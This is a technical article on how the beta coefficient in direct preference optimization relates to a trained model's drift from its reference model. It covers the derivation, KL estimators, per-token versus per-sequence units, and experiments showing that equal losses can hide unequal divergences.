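# How the beta coefficient in direct preference optimization controls drift from the reference model in practice

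## What beta is and where it comes from

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. For each prompt, the training data contain two responses and a record of which one a judge preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO skips both steps and runs as ordinary classification on the pairs. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, developers needed some months to find data and settings that worked, above all surprisingly low learning rates. From October 2023 on, developers used DPO or a variant of it to train Zephyr-β, Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4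 340B and many other models.

The DPO loss has one coefficient that the user must choose, beta (β). In the RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, beta sets how far the trained model may move from the model it started from, and this is how beta is usually described. That description may not hold for an actual training run, and the derivation shows where training can differ from the objective.

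### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation of an open-source implementation, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green."

To learn from such pairs, DPO needs an assumption about how judges choose. It takes over the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

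$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If "blue" has a reward of 1 and "green" a reward of 0, a judge picks "blue" with probability σ(1), about 0.73. A difference of 3 raises this to 0.95. Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on that.

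The reference model is a frozen model that DPO compares with the model being trained. It is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good example responses. Where no such model existed, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. If the user supplies no reference model, the Hugging Face trainer uses the model as it was before DPO began. The two models then start out identical, and any later difference between them comes from training.

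### The penalty that beta used to multiply

Beta is older than DPO. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model to the picks, and then used reinforcement learning to make a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 score well on it. From the reward they subtracted β times the log of the probability the trained model gave the response, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Averaged over the trained model's own responses, that log is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference, the objective reads:

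$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Each nat of divergence (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) subtracts β units of reward. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to keep some randomness in the outputs and to keep the model in the region where the reward model was still valid. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to preserve coherence and topic, because the annotators judged only style. Even with this explicit penalty, runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

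### From the penalized objective to the DPO loss

The derivation begins by solving the objective exactly, as if π could be any distribution at all. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and puts everything inside one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, the normalizer Z(x), repairs that and adds only a term −log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best model is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward:

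$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 and "green" and "grey" 0.25 each, and that the reward is 1 for "blue" and 0 for the other two. With β = 1, the weight of "blue" rises to 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36, the other two keep 0.25, and their sum, Z, is about 1.86. The optimal policy gives "blue" a probability of 0.73 and each of the others 0.13.

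For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), since it sums over every possible response. DPO gets around the obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term, β log Z, is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels within a pair. In the example, β log Z is 0.62, so the reward is 0.38 + 0.62 = 1 for "blue" and −0.62 + 0.62 = 0 for "green". The difference is 1 with or without the 0.62.

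What remains is a formula for the probability of a judge's choice that contains only the two models. Rafailov and colleagues put the model under training, π_θ, in the place of π* and maximize the probability of the choices in the data. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right) = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

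averaged over the data set. The short form on the right, with Δ for the difference of the two logarithms, follows Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The change of variables costs no generality: Rafailov and colleagues prove that some model can represent any reward function in this way, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference gives every response a probability above zero.

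The derivation also implicitly fixes the units of reward, because Bradley-Terry as written assumes that a reward difference of 1 corresponds to 73 percent agreement among judges. Kruzhilov writes the noisiness of the judges as a separate scale s and the weight on the KL penalty as λ. The coefficient in the loss then becomes λ/s, so the choice of beta partly reflects an assumption about how reliable the labels are. The conventional formula sets s to 1.

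### Log-ratio, margin, implicit reward and the two divergences

Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives "blue" 0.6, "green" 0.15 and "grey" 0.25, against 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the reference.

The log-ratio of a response is log(p/q), where p is its probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the reference. It is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for "blue" and log(0.15/0.25) = −0.51 for "green". The margin Δ is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, here 0.18 − (−0.51) = 0.69.

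Multiplying a log-ratio by beta gives the implicit reward. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.018 and −0.051, so the implicit reward margin βΔ is 0.069. The loss is 0.659, down from log 2 = 0.693 at the start, when Δ was zero. The Hugging Face trainer logs the values already multiplied by beta, under names such as "rewards/margins", so readers have to divide the logged margin by beta to recover Δ.

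Real margins are much larger than these because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time. If the log-probability rises by 0.05 per token over a chosen response of 100 tokens and falls by 0.05 per token over a rejected response of the same length, the margin is 10.

Drift is the movement of the whole distribution away from the reference, so it is measured by averaging over responses, and the result depends on which model supplies them. Reverse KL, KL(π_θ || π_ref), which appears in the RLHF objective, averages the log-ratio over responses from the trained model, which gives 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.15 × 0.511 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.033 nats. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π_θ), averages the negative of the log-ratio over responses from the reference, giving −0.5 × 0.182 + 0.25 × 0.511 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.037 nats. The two are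 nearly equal while the models are close, but forward KL rises far more than reverse KL when the trained model almost stops giving responses that the reference gives often.

### The standard reading of beta

In *Lecture 6*, a course lecture on DPO, Lambert gives the standard reading that a large beta keeps the model close to the reference, while a small beta leaves it free to deviate and may lead it to over-optimize. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* states that "Higher beta means less divergence from the initial policy." A comment in the first published code for the loss, in the appendix of the 2023 paper, describes beta as a temperature controlling the strength of the KL penalty. Lambert makes the stronger claim in the textbook that beta sets the KL distance explicitly. Kruzhilov calls such descriptions the KL-control interpretation.

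It is correct for the exact optimum with a given reward. The table continues the "blue" and "green" example, with the rewards fixed at 1, 0 and 0 and only beta changing.

| β | Probability of "blue" at the optimum | Margin Δ | βΔ | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
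| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 4.31 |

The preferences determine the product βΔ, which is 1 in every row because 73 percent of judges favor "blue" and σ(1) is 0.73. Beta controls how much that preference changes the probabilities. At the optimum, the margin Δ equals the reward difference divided by beta, so halving beta doubles the margin. It does not double the divergence, which in the reverse direction can never exceed log 2 = 0.69 in this example, because the probability of "blue" started at one half and cannot go above 1.

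All of this depends on beta's role in the original objective, where it multiplies a KL divergence. The DPO loss contains no KL term. For each pair, the code computes the loss from the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the trained and reference models. It does not sample from the trained model or average over other responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, since it enters only through the reference model's presence in the loss. This implicit constraint sets no lower limit on the probability of either response. If the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by 3, Δ and the loss do not change.

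What beta does to the training itself is visible in the gradient, the direction and size of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, scaled by a factor σ(−βΔ) that shrinks as the margin Δ between them grows. The factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 2 when β = 0.5, or at a margin of 10 when β = 0.1. A small beta therefore keeps each pair contributing to the updates for longer, which is how a loss without a KL term can still produce the pattern in the table. But beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so it acts much like a learning rate, and a run may not reach the optimum the table describes. At a fixed learning rate, for example, Kruzhilov found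 the largest divergence at an intermediate beta.

### The values in the original paper

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, with batches of 64 pairs, the RMSprop optimizer and a learning rate that rose to 1e-6 over the first 150 steps. They used these settings to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for single-turn dialogue on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they used β = 0.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. They had not meaningfully tuned β, so the 61 percent may understate what DPO could reach.

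The original DPO paper reports only one experiment that varies beta. GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and the paper plots average reward against reverse KL, both measured every 100 training steps. DPO earned more reward than the competing methods at every level of divergence. This is the experiment that best supports DPO as a solution to the KL-penalized objective, but it compares methods by measured KL, so it doesn't show how closely a given beta predicts that KL.

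These 2023 models were small, and the usual settings have since changed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), whose experiments include the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, uses β = 0.01, a tenth of the original default, with a learning rate of 5e-7. It calls both values standard choices for its setting.

### Over-optimization

A model has to move away from the reference to learn from the preferences, but moving too far can lead to over-optimization, in which further training or drift lowers the true quality of the responses while the training objective keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in RLHF by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimized against those. As the KL divergence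 from the starting model grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. DPO trains no separate proxy, and the 2023 paper left open whether the effect would appear there, noting a slight late decline in its dialogue results. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries at seven values of beta, and the win rate also rose and then fell as divergence grew. Some runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

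*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference model, until the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data. Further divergence adds risk but no gain. The experiments use a trained reward model to select or reweight responses, so the formula does not translate directly into a value of beta for DPO.

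Anyone who sets beta or evaluates a training run therefore has to ask how far the model moved from its reference and whether that movement improved its responses. If either result is disappointing, they then have to decide whether to change beta, the learning rate, or the length of training.

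## Measuring how far a trained model has moved

DPO never samples from the model it trains, so its usual logs contain no estimate of reverse KL. Estimating it requires separately generating new responses with the trained model and scoring them with both that model and the reference model.

### Sampling and scoring

The procedure follows the definition of reverse KL as the average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses.

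1. Choose a few hundred prompts that were not in the training data, and use the same ones for every checkpoint and every run.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the trained model at temperature 1, that is, from its unmodified probabilities.
3. For every token of a response, including the one that ends it, subtract the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the trained model. Add up the differences over the response.
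4. Average the sums over all responses.

With N prompts and M responses to each, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta\big(y^{(i,m)}_t\mid x_i,\,y^{(i,m)}_{<t}\big)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(y^{(i,m)}_t\mid x_i,\,y^{(i,m)}_{<t}\big)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 work on over-optimization, used 256 held-out prompts and responses of at most 512 tokens. Kruzhilov also used 256 prompts, with 8 responses to each, for a total of 2,048 responses.

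The temperature matters because lowering it favors responses the trained model already prefers, which tend to have high log-ratios. In the earlier color example, the trained model gives "blue" 0.6, "green" 0.15 and "grey" 0.25, and the reverse KL is 0.033 nats. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "blue" comes up 81 percent of the time and the average log-ratio is 0.12. Always taking the most likely response gives 0.18, more than five times the true value.

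Limiting response length can lower the expected KL but not raise it, because each further token adds an amount that is never negative on average. A simple way to check the code is to run it before the first DPO update. If the reference is the starting model, every log-ratio should be zero. Any other value means that the code scores the two models differently, for instance because dropout is switched on in one of them.

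### Noise, and estimators that reduce it

The KL divergence can't be negative, but an estimate averaged over a finite sample can, because the log-ratio of a single response can be negative. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, with β = 0.1 on the HelpSteer3 preference data, the estimate after the first epoch was −0.0033 nats per token. It was negative because the model had hardly moved and the sampling noise was larger than the true KL.

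Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, illustrated the problem with two normal distributions. The standard deviation of a single log-ratio was 20 times the true KL when that KL was 0.005, but only twice the true KL when it was 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the true KL takes 40,000 independent samples in the first case and 400 in the second. With language models, the plain average also works much better for a model that has moved far from its reference than for one that is still close to it.

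Schulman's remedy uses the ratio r of the reference probability to the trained probability of each sampled response. The plain estimator is −log r, which he calls k1. He compares it with two others:

$$k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

Neither k2 nor k3 can be negative. k2 is biased, by 0.2 percent in the first example and 25 percent in the second. k3 is unbiased, because r − 1 averages to zero over samples from the trained model. In the color example, k3 is 0.016 for "blue", 0.156 for "green" and 0 for "grey", and its average, 0.6 × 0.016 + 0.15 × 0.156, is again 0.033. With the bell curves at a KL of 0.005, k3 cut the standard deviation from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times, so about 200 samples would give the same precision as 40,000 without it. At a KL of 0.5, k3 cut the standard deviation only from 2 times the true value to 1.7 times.

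For whole responses from a model that has moved far, k3 can be much worse than the plain average. If the trained model produces a response whose log-probability is 10 nats higher under the reference, r is about 22,000, and this one response dominates the average. If the sample contains no such response, the estimate can be up to 1 nat too low. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested this on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and repeated the estimate many times with one response per prompt. The plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 on whole responses gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's bias to numerical instability in computing r.

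Their own estimator uses more of what the models compute. At every position in a sampled response, both models assign a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the plain estimator uses only the probability of the token that the trained model happened to pick. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions and add these values up over the response:

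$$\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization: it replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be computed. What remains random is the text up to each position. The result is unbiased and never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is no higher than that of the plain average. On the film reviews it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which corresponds to about half the variance, so half as many responses give the same precision. The running time grows at the same rate as before, since both models compute the full distributions anyway, but the code has to keep them long enough to compare them.

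At a divergence of several nats, the plain average over a few hundred prompts was already accurate to within a few percent on those prompts. The token-by-token method is most useful for runs that stay close to the reference. With either method, the error bar should be calculated from the spread between prompts, because eight responses to one prompt are weak evidence of how the model behaves on others.

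Some libraries apply k3 to single tokens, where r is much less extreme than for a whole response. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation of one such function, states that the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model itself. DPO training code already has the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but passing those to the function would give a positive number that could be mistaken for a KL and estimates neither the reverse nor the forward KL.

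### Nats per response and nats per token

Summing log-ratios over a response gives a KL per sequence. Many papers divide by length and report a KL per token, which is far smaller. A divergence of 6.76 nats per sequence is 0.27 nats per token if the responses average 25 tokens, and 0.023 if they average 300. One of Kruzhilov's runs ended at 0.278 nats per token, which would be about 83 nats per sequence for responses of 300 tokens.

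Multiplying the per-token KL by the average response length gives the KL per sequence only if the per-token figure is the total log-ratio divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 400, and each has a log-ratio of 20. The KL per sequence is 20. Dividing the total log-ratio of 40 by 500 tokens gives 0.08 per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 250 gives 20 again. Averaging the two responses' per-token rates, 0.2 and 0.05, gives 0.125 instead, which would convert to about 31.

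Rafailov and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models trained with DPO write longer and longer responses, even after their win rate has stopped improving. The KL per sequence can then rise only because there are more tokens, while the KL per token stays flat. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted the log-ratios of sampled responses to response length, length explained more of the variation in their 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in runs with a tighter constraint. Average length is therefore worth recording alongside both versions of the KL.

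Papers also use "forward KL" for opposite directions. Kruzhilov uses it for KL(π_θ || π_ref), the average over the trained model's responses, while Rafailov and colleagues use it for KL(π_ref || π_θ), the average over the reference model's responses. Checking which model produced the samples shows which direction a paper measured. The two values can differ greatly. At β = 0.1 in the earlier table, the forward KL was about six times the reverse KL. Some plots show the square root of the KL, so a 5 on the axis means 25 nats.

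Two KL values are comparable only if they have the same direction and unit and come from the same prompts, with responses of similar length. A threshold from a paper on short summaries is of little use for a chat model that writes several hundred tokens per answer.

### Why chosen responses become less likely

During DPO training, the log-probability of the chosen responses often falls, even though the loss is supposed to favor them. This is expected in the standard pipeline, and the size of the fall is a rough measure of drift.

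The argument that Rafailov and colleagues give starts from how developers usually make the reference model, which is by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If that fine-tuning succeeded, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference, and an average over the former approximates an average over the latter:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim\mathrm{data}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

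The right-hand side is zero when training begins and becomes negative as soon as the two models differ. Whatever the model learns, it must lower the probability of some of the reference model's responses. Averaged over all the reference model's responses, the decreases in log-probability outweigh the increases, as in the color example.

The Hugging Face trainer logs the average implicit reward of the chosen responses as "rewards/chosen". Dividing this average by −β gives an estimate of forward KL in nats per sequence. A value of −1.5 at β = 0.1 suggests a forward KL of about 15. The average should come from held-out pairs, because the loss acts directly on the chosen responses in the training set.

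Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this estimate. The plots closely resembled those for the sampled KL. As the chosen responses became less likely, the win rate first rose and then fell. They conclude that the falling likelihood is not necessarily a problem and is even needed for improvement. But a falling likelihood doesn't show whether a run has passed the peak win rate.

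The approximation depends on how closely the chosen responses resemble what the reference would write. They may not resemble it when a ready-made instruction model is trained on a public preference data set, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct was in most of Kruzhilov's runs. The average log-ratio of the chosen responses could then rise even while the model drifts. A direct estimate of forward KL doesn't depend on this resemblance and takes little compute to repeat. Since the reference is frozen, one set of its responses is enough for the whole run, and each checkpoint only has to score them.

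### Equal losses, unequal divergences

Sampling takes time, so many people judge a run by the numbers the trainer already logs. The loss is the most obvious, but it depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A run with β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 has the same loss on a pair, 0.313, as a run with β = 0.02 and a margin of 50.

Kruzhilov's experiments from August 2026 show how much this can conceal. Beta also scales the size of the updates, so each of the four comparisons used two runs with different betas and learning rates but the same product of the two. All runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. The table gives the results after six epochs. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 are public preference data sets, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

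| Data and model | β (learning rate) | Validation loss | Reverse KL per token | KL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 (1e-3) and 0.02 (5e-4) | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.814 and 0.278 | 2.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 (2e-4) and 0.1 (1e-4) | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 | 10.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 (3e-4) and 0.03 (1e-4) | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.721 and 0.116 | 6.2 |
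| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 (3e-3) and 0.015 (1e-3) | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.056 and 1.325 | 3.1 |

The first comparison is the best supported, with four random seeds per setting. From the end of the first epoch on, the two validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, but the KL of the run with β = 0.01 was always about three to four times that of the run with β = 0.02. Despite the similar losses, the model that had moved further performed worse. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, the run with β = 0.01 won 48.6 percent of the time and the run with β = 0.02 won 62.4 percent, after a correction for answer length. On IFEval, which checks by program whether a model followed explicit instructions, the run with β = 0.02 scored about 2 points higher.

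The other three comparisons used one seed each. The tenfold ratio on HelpSteer3 is uncertain because the smaller KL is close to the noise level that produced a negative estimate in the same run five epochs earlier. On HH-RLHF, the losses differed by up to 0.03 in the early epochs, so equal products of beta and learning rate don't guarantee equal losses.

The loss can also stay nearly flat within a single run while the model keeps moving away from the reference. Between the third and sixth epochs of the UltraFeedback run with β = 0.01, the validation loss fell by less than 1 percent, from 0.526 to 0.521, while the KL rose by 27 percent, from 0.639 to 0.814 nats per token.

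As a partial fix, Kruzhilov proposes subtracting log 2 from the loss and dividing the result by beta. This removes most of the dependence on beta and leaves a number that follows the margin. For the two UltraFeedback runs, it turns losses of 0.521 and 0.522 into about −17 and −9.

The margin does not measure drift. In a sweep over beta on HelpSteer3 at a fixed learning rate, Kruzhilov found that the average margin and the KL mostly rose and fell together. But two of the runs had nearly the same average margin and different KLs. At β = 0.001 the margin was 28 and the KL was 0.353 nats per token, while at β = 0.04 the margin was 29 and the KL was 0.130. Kruzhilov therefore proposes no general formula for converting between margin and KL.

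### Preference accuracy and win rate

Trainers also log preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It depends only on the sign of Δ, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 counts as much as one with a margin of 100. A model can therefore keep moving long after its accuracy has leveled off.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to quality. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with GPT-4-judged win rates across their Pythia models and settings of beta. For DPO, they found little or no correlation. For IPO, a variant with a squared loss, they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. Training loss was no better a predictor, unlike in pretraining and instruction tuning, where a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

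One reason is that accuracy and loss measure how the model ranks responses written by someone else or by an earlier model, while the win rate measures what the trained model writes now. DPO can shift probability toward responses that appear nowhere in the preference data. The 2024 experiments used small models and mainly one summarization task, so the correlations may differ elsewhere. However, Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs showed a similar result for the loss with a newer model and a different task.

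## Why a fixed beta does not fix the divergence

Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs reached nearly equal losses at very different distances from the reference model. Beta limits that distance only at the exact optimum of the penalized objective from which DPO was derived. A real run can miss that optimum because of its labels, its data or its model, and raising beta often doesn't help.

### The limit at the exact optimum

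Suppose that the rewards of all responses to a prompt lie within a range R, so that the best response earns at most R more than the worst. The optimal model π* scores at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference does, and the reference pays no penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]$$

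$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{R}{\beta}$$

With R = 1, the reverse KL cannot exceed 0.2 nats at β = 5, 1 nat at β = 1 or 10 nats at β = 0.1. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor between roughly exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β).

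At the small betas now in use, this limit is very loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.01, it is 500 nats per response, or 1.67 nats per token for a 300-token response. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback run with β = 0.01, the weaker of the pair, ended well within that limit.

A deeper problem is that R is the range of the reward, and DPO has no separate reward. The derivation implies that any model that gives every response a nonzero probability is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The limit therefore holds after every run, but R is then the range of the implicit rewards that the run produced. If the log-ratios span 200 nats at β = 0.1, then R is 20 and the limit is 200 nats, the same span used to calculate R. Beta limits the drift only if something else limits the implicit rewards. The frozen reward model does this in RLHF, but only the preference labels can do it in DPO.

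### Labels without noise

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. If 75 percent of judges prefer the first, the average DPO loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.75, which gives a margin of Δ = (ln 3)/β. At β = 1, the model gives the first response a probability of 0.75, and the reverse KL is 0.13 nats. At β = 0.1, the probability is 0.99998 and the reverse KL is about 0.69 nats, close to the maximum of ln 2.

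This optimum is finite only because a quarter of the labels favor the other response. A larger margin lowers the loss on most labels but raises it on the rest, and the two effects eventually balance. With a single label, or several that all agree, the loss −log σ(βΔ) keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. The optimal margin is then infinite and the KL approaches log 2, whether beta is 0.1 or 100.

This argument comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). It matters in practice because preference data often contain only one label per pair, which makes every observed preference unanimous. Unanimity remains common even with three labels per pair. If each judge independently prefers the first response with probability 0.8, all three agree 52 percent of the time.

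Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with three responses and no prompt. The data contained each of the three possible pairs once, with labels that put the responses in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every beta they tried. They also found that, at every beta, a response that never won a comparison ended up with zero probability.

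RLHF has the same weakness in principle, since unanimous labels also require infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits the labels and keeps the rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their remedy, IPO, replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target:

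$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target follows from maximizing the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, instead of its log-odds, which can grow without limit. In the two-response example with unanimous labels, suppose each response is compared with a random draw from the two, and a comparison with itself counts as half a win. The first response then wins three quarters of its comparisons, and the second wins one quarter. The target margin is the difference, 1/2, divided by beta. The table compares the reverse KL at the optimum, in nats, for the two losses.

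| β | DPO, 75% agreement | DPO, 99% agreement | DPO, unanimous | IPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

DPO assumes that the labels reveal how strongly judges prefer one response, and this assumption fails when the labels are unanimous. Raising beta then doesn't move DPO's optimum, but it can change where a run of limited length stops. The factor σ(−βΔ) in the gradient falls to 0.01 at a margin Δ of 46 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of 4.6 when β = 1. This may be why beta often has a visible effect in practice. In the one-epoch Pythia runs by Rafailov and colleagues, the final KL depended clearly on beta, and IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO.

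### Responses that appear in no pair

IPO fixes the margin, which is only a difference between the two responses in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO and DPO both control the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but don't keep either probability near its reference value.

Rafailov and colleagues put this in matrix form in their 2024 work on over-optimization. The log-ratios of all possible responses form a vector v. Each preference pair is a row of a matrix Q, with +1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected response and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends on the model only through βQv, so adding a vector u to v leaves the loss unchanged if Qu = 0. The set of all such vectors is the null space of Q. It is very large because Q has one row per pair but one column for every response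 a model could write.

The DPO loss stays the same when the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses fall by the same amount. Since probabilities must sum to 1, other responses must gain the probability that these two lose. Responses that appear in no preference pair can gain it without affecting the loss.

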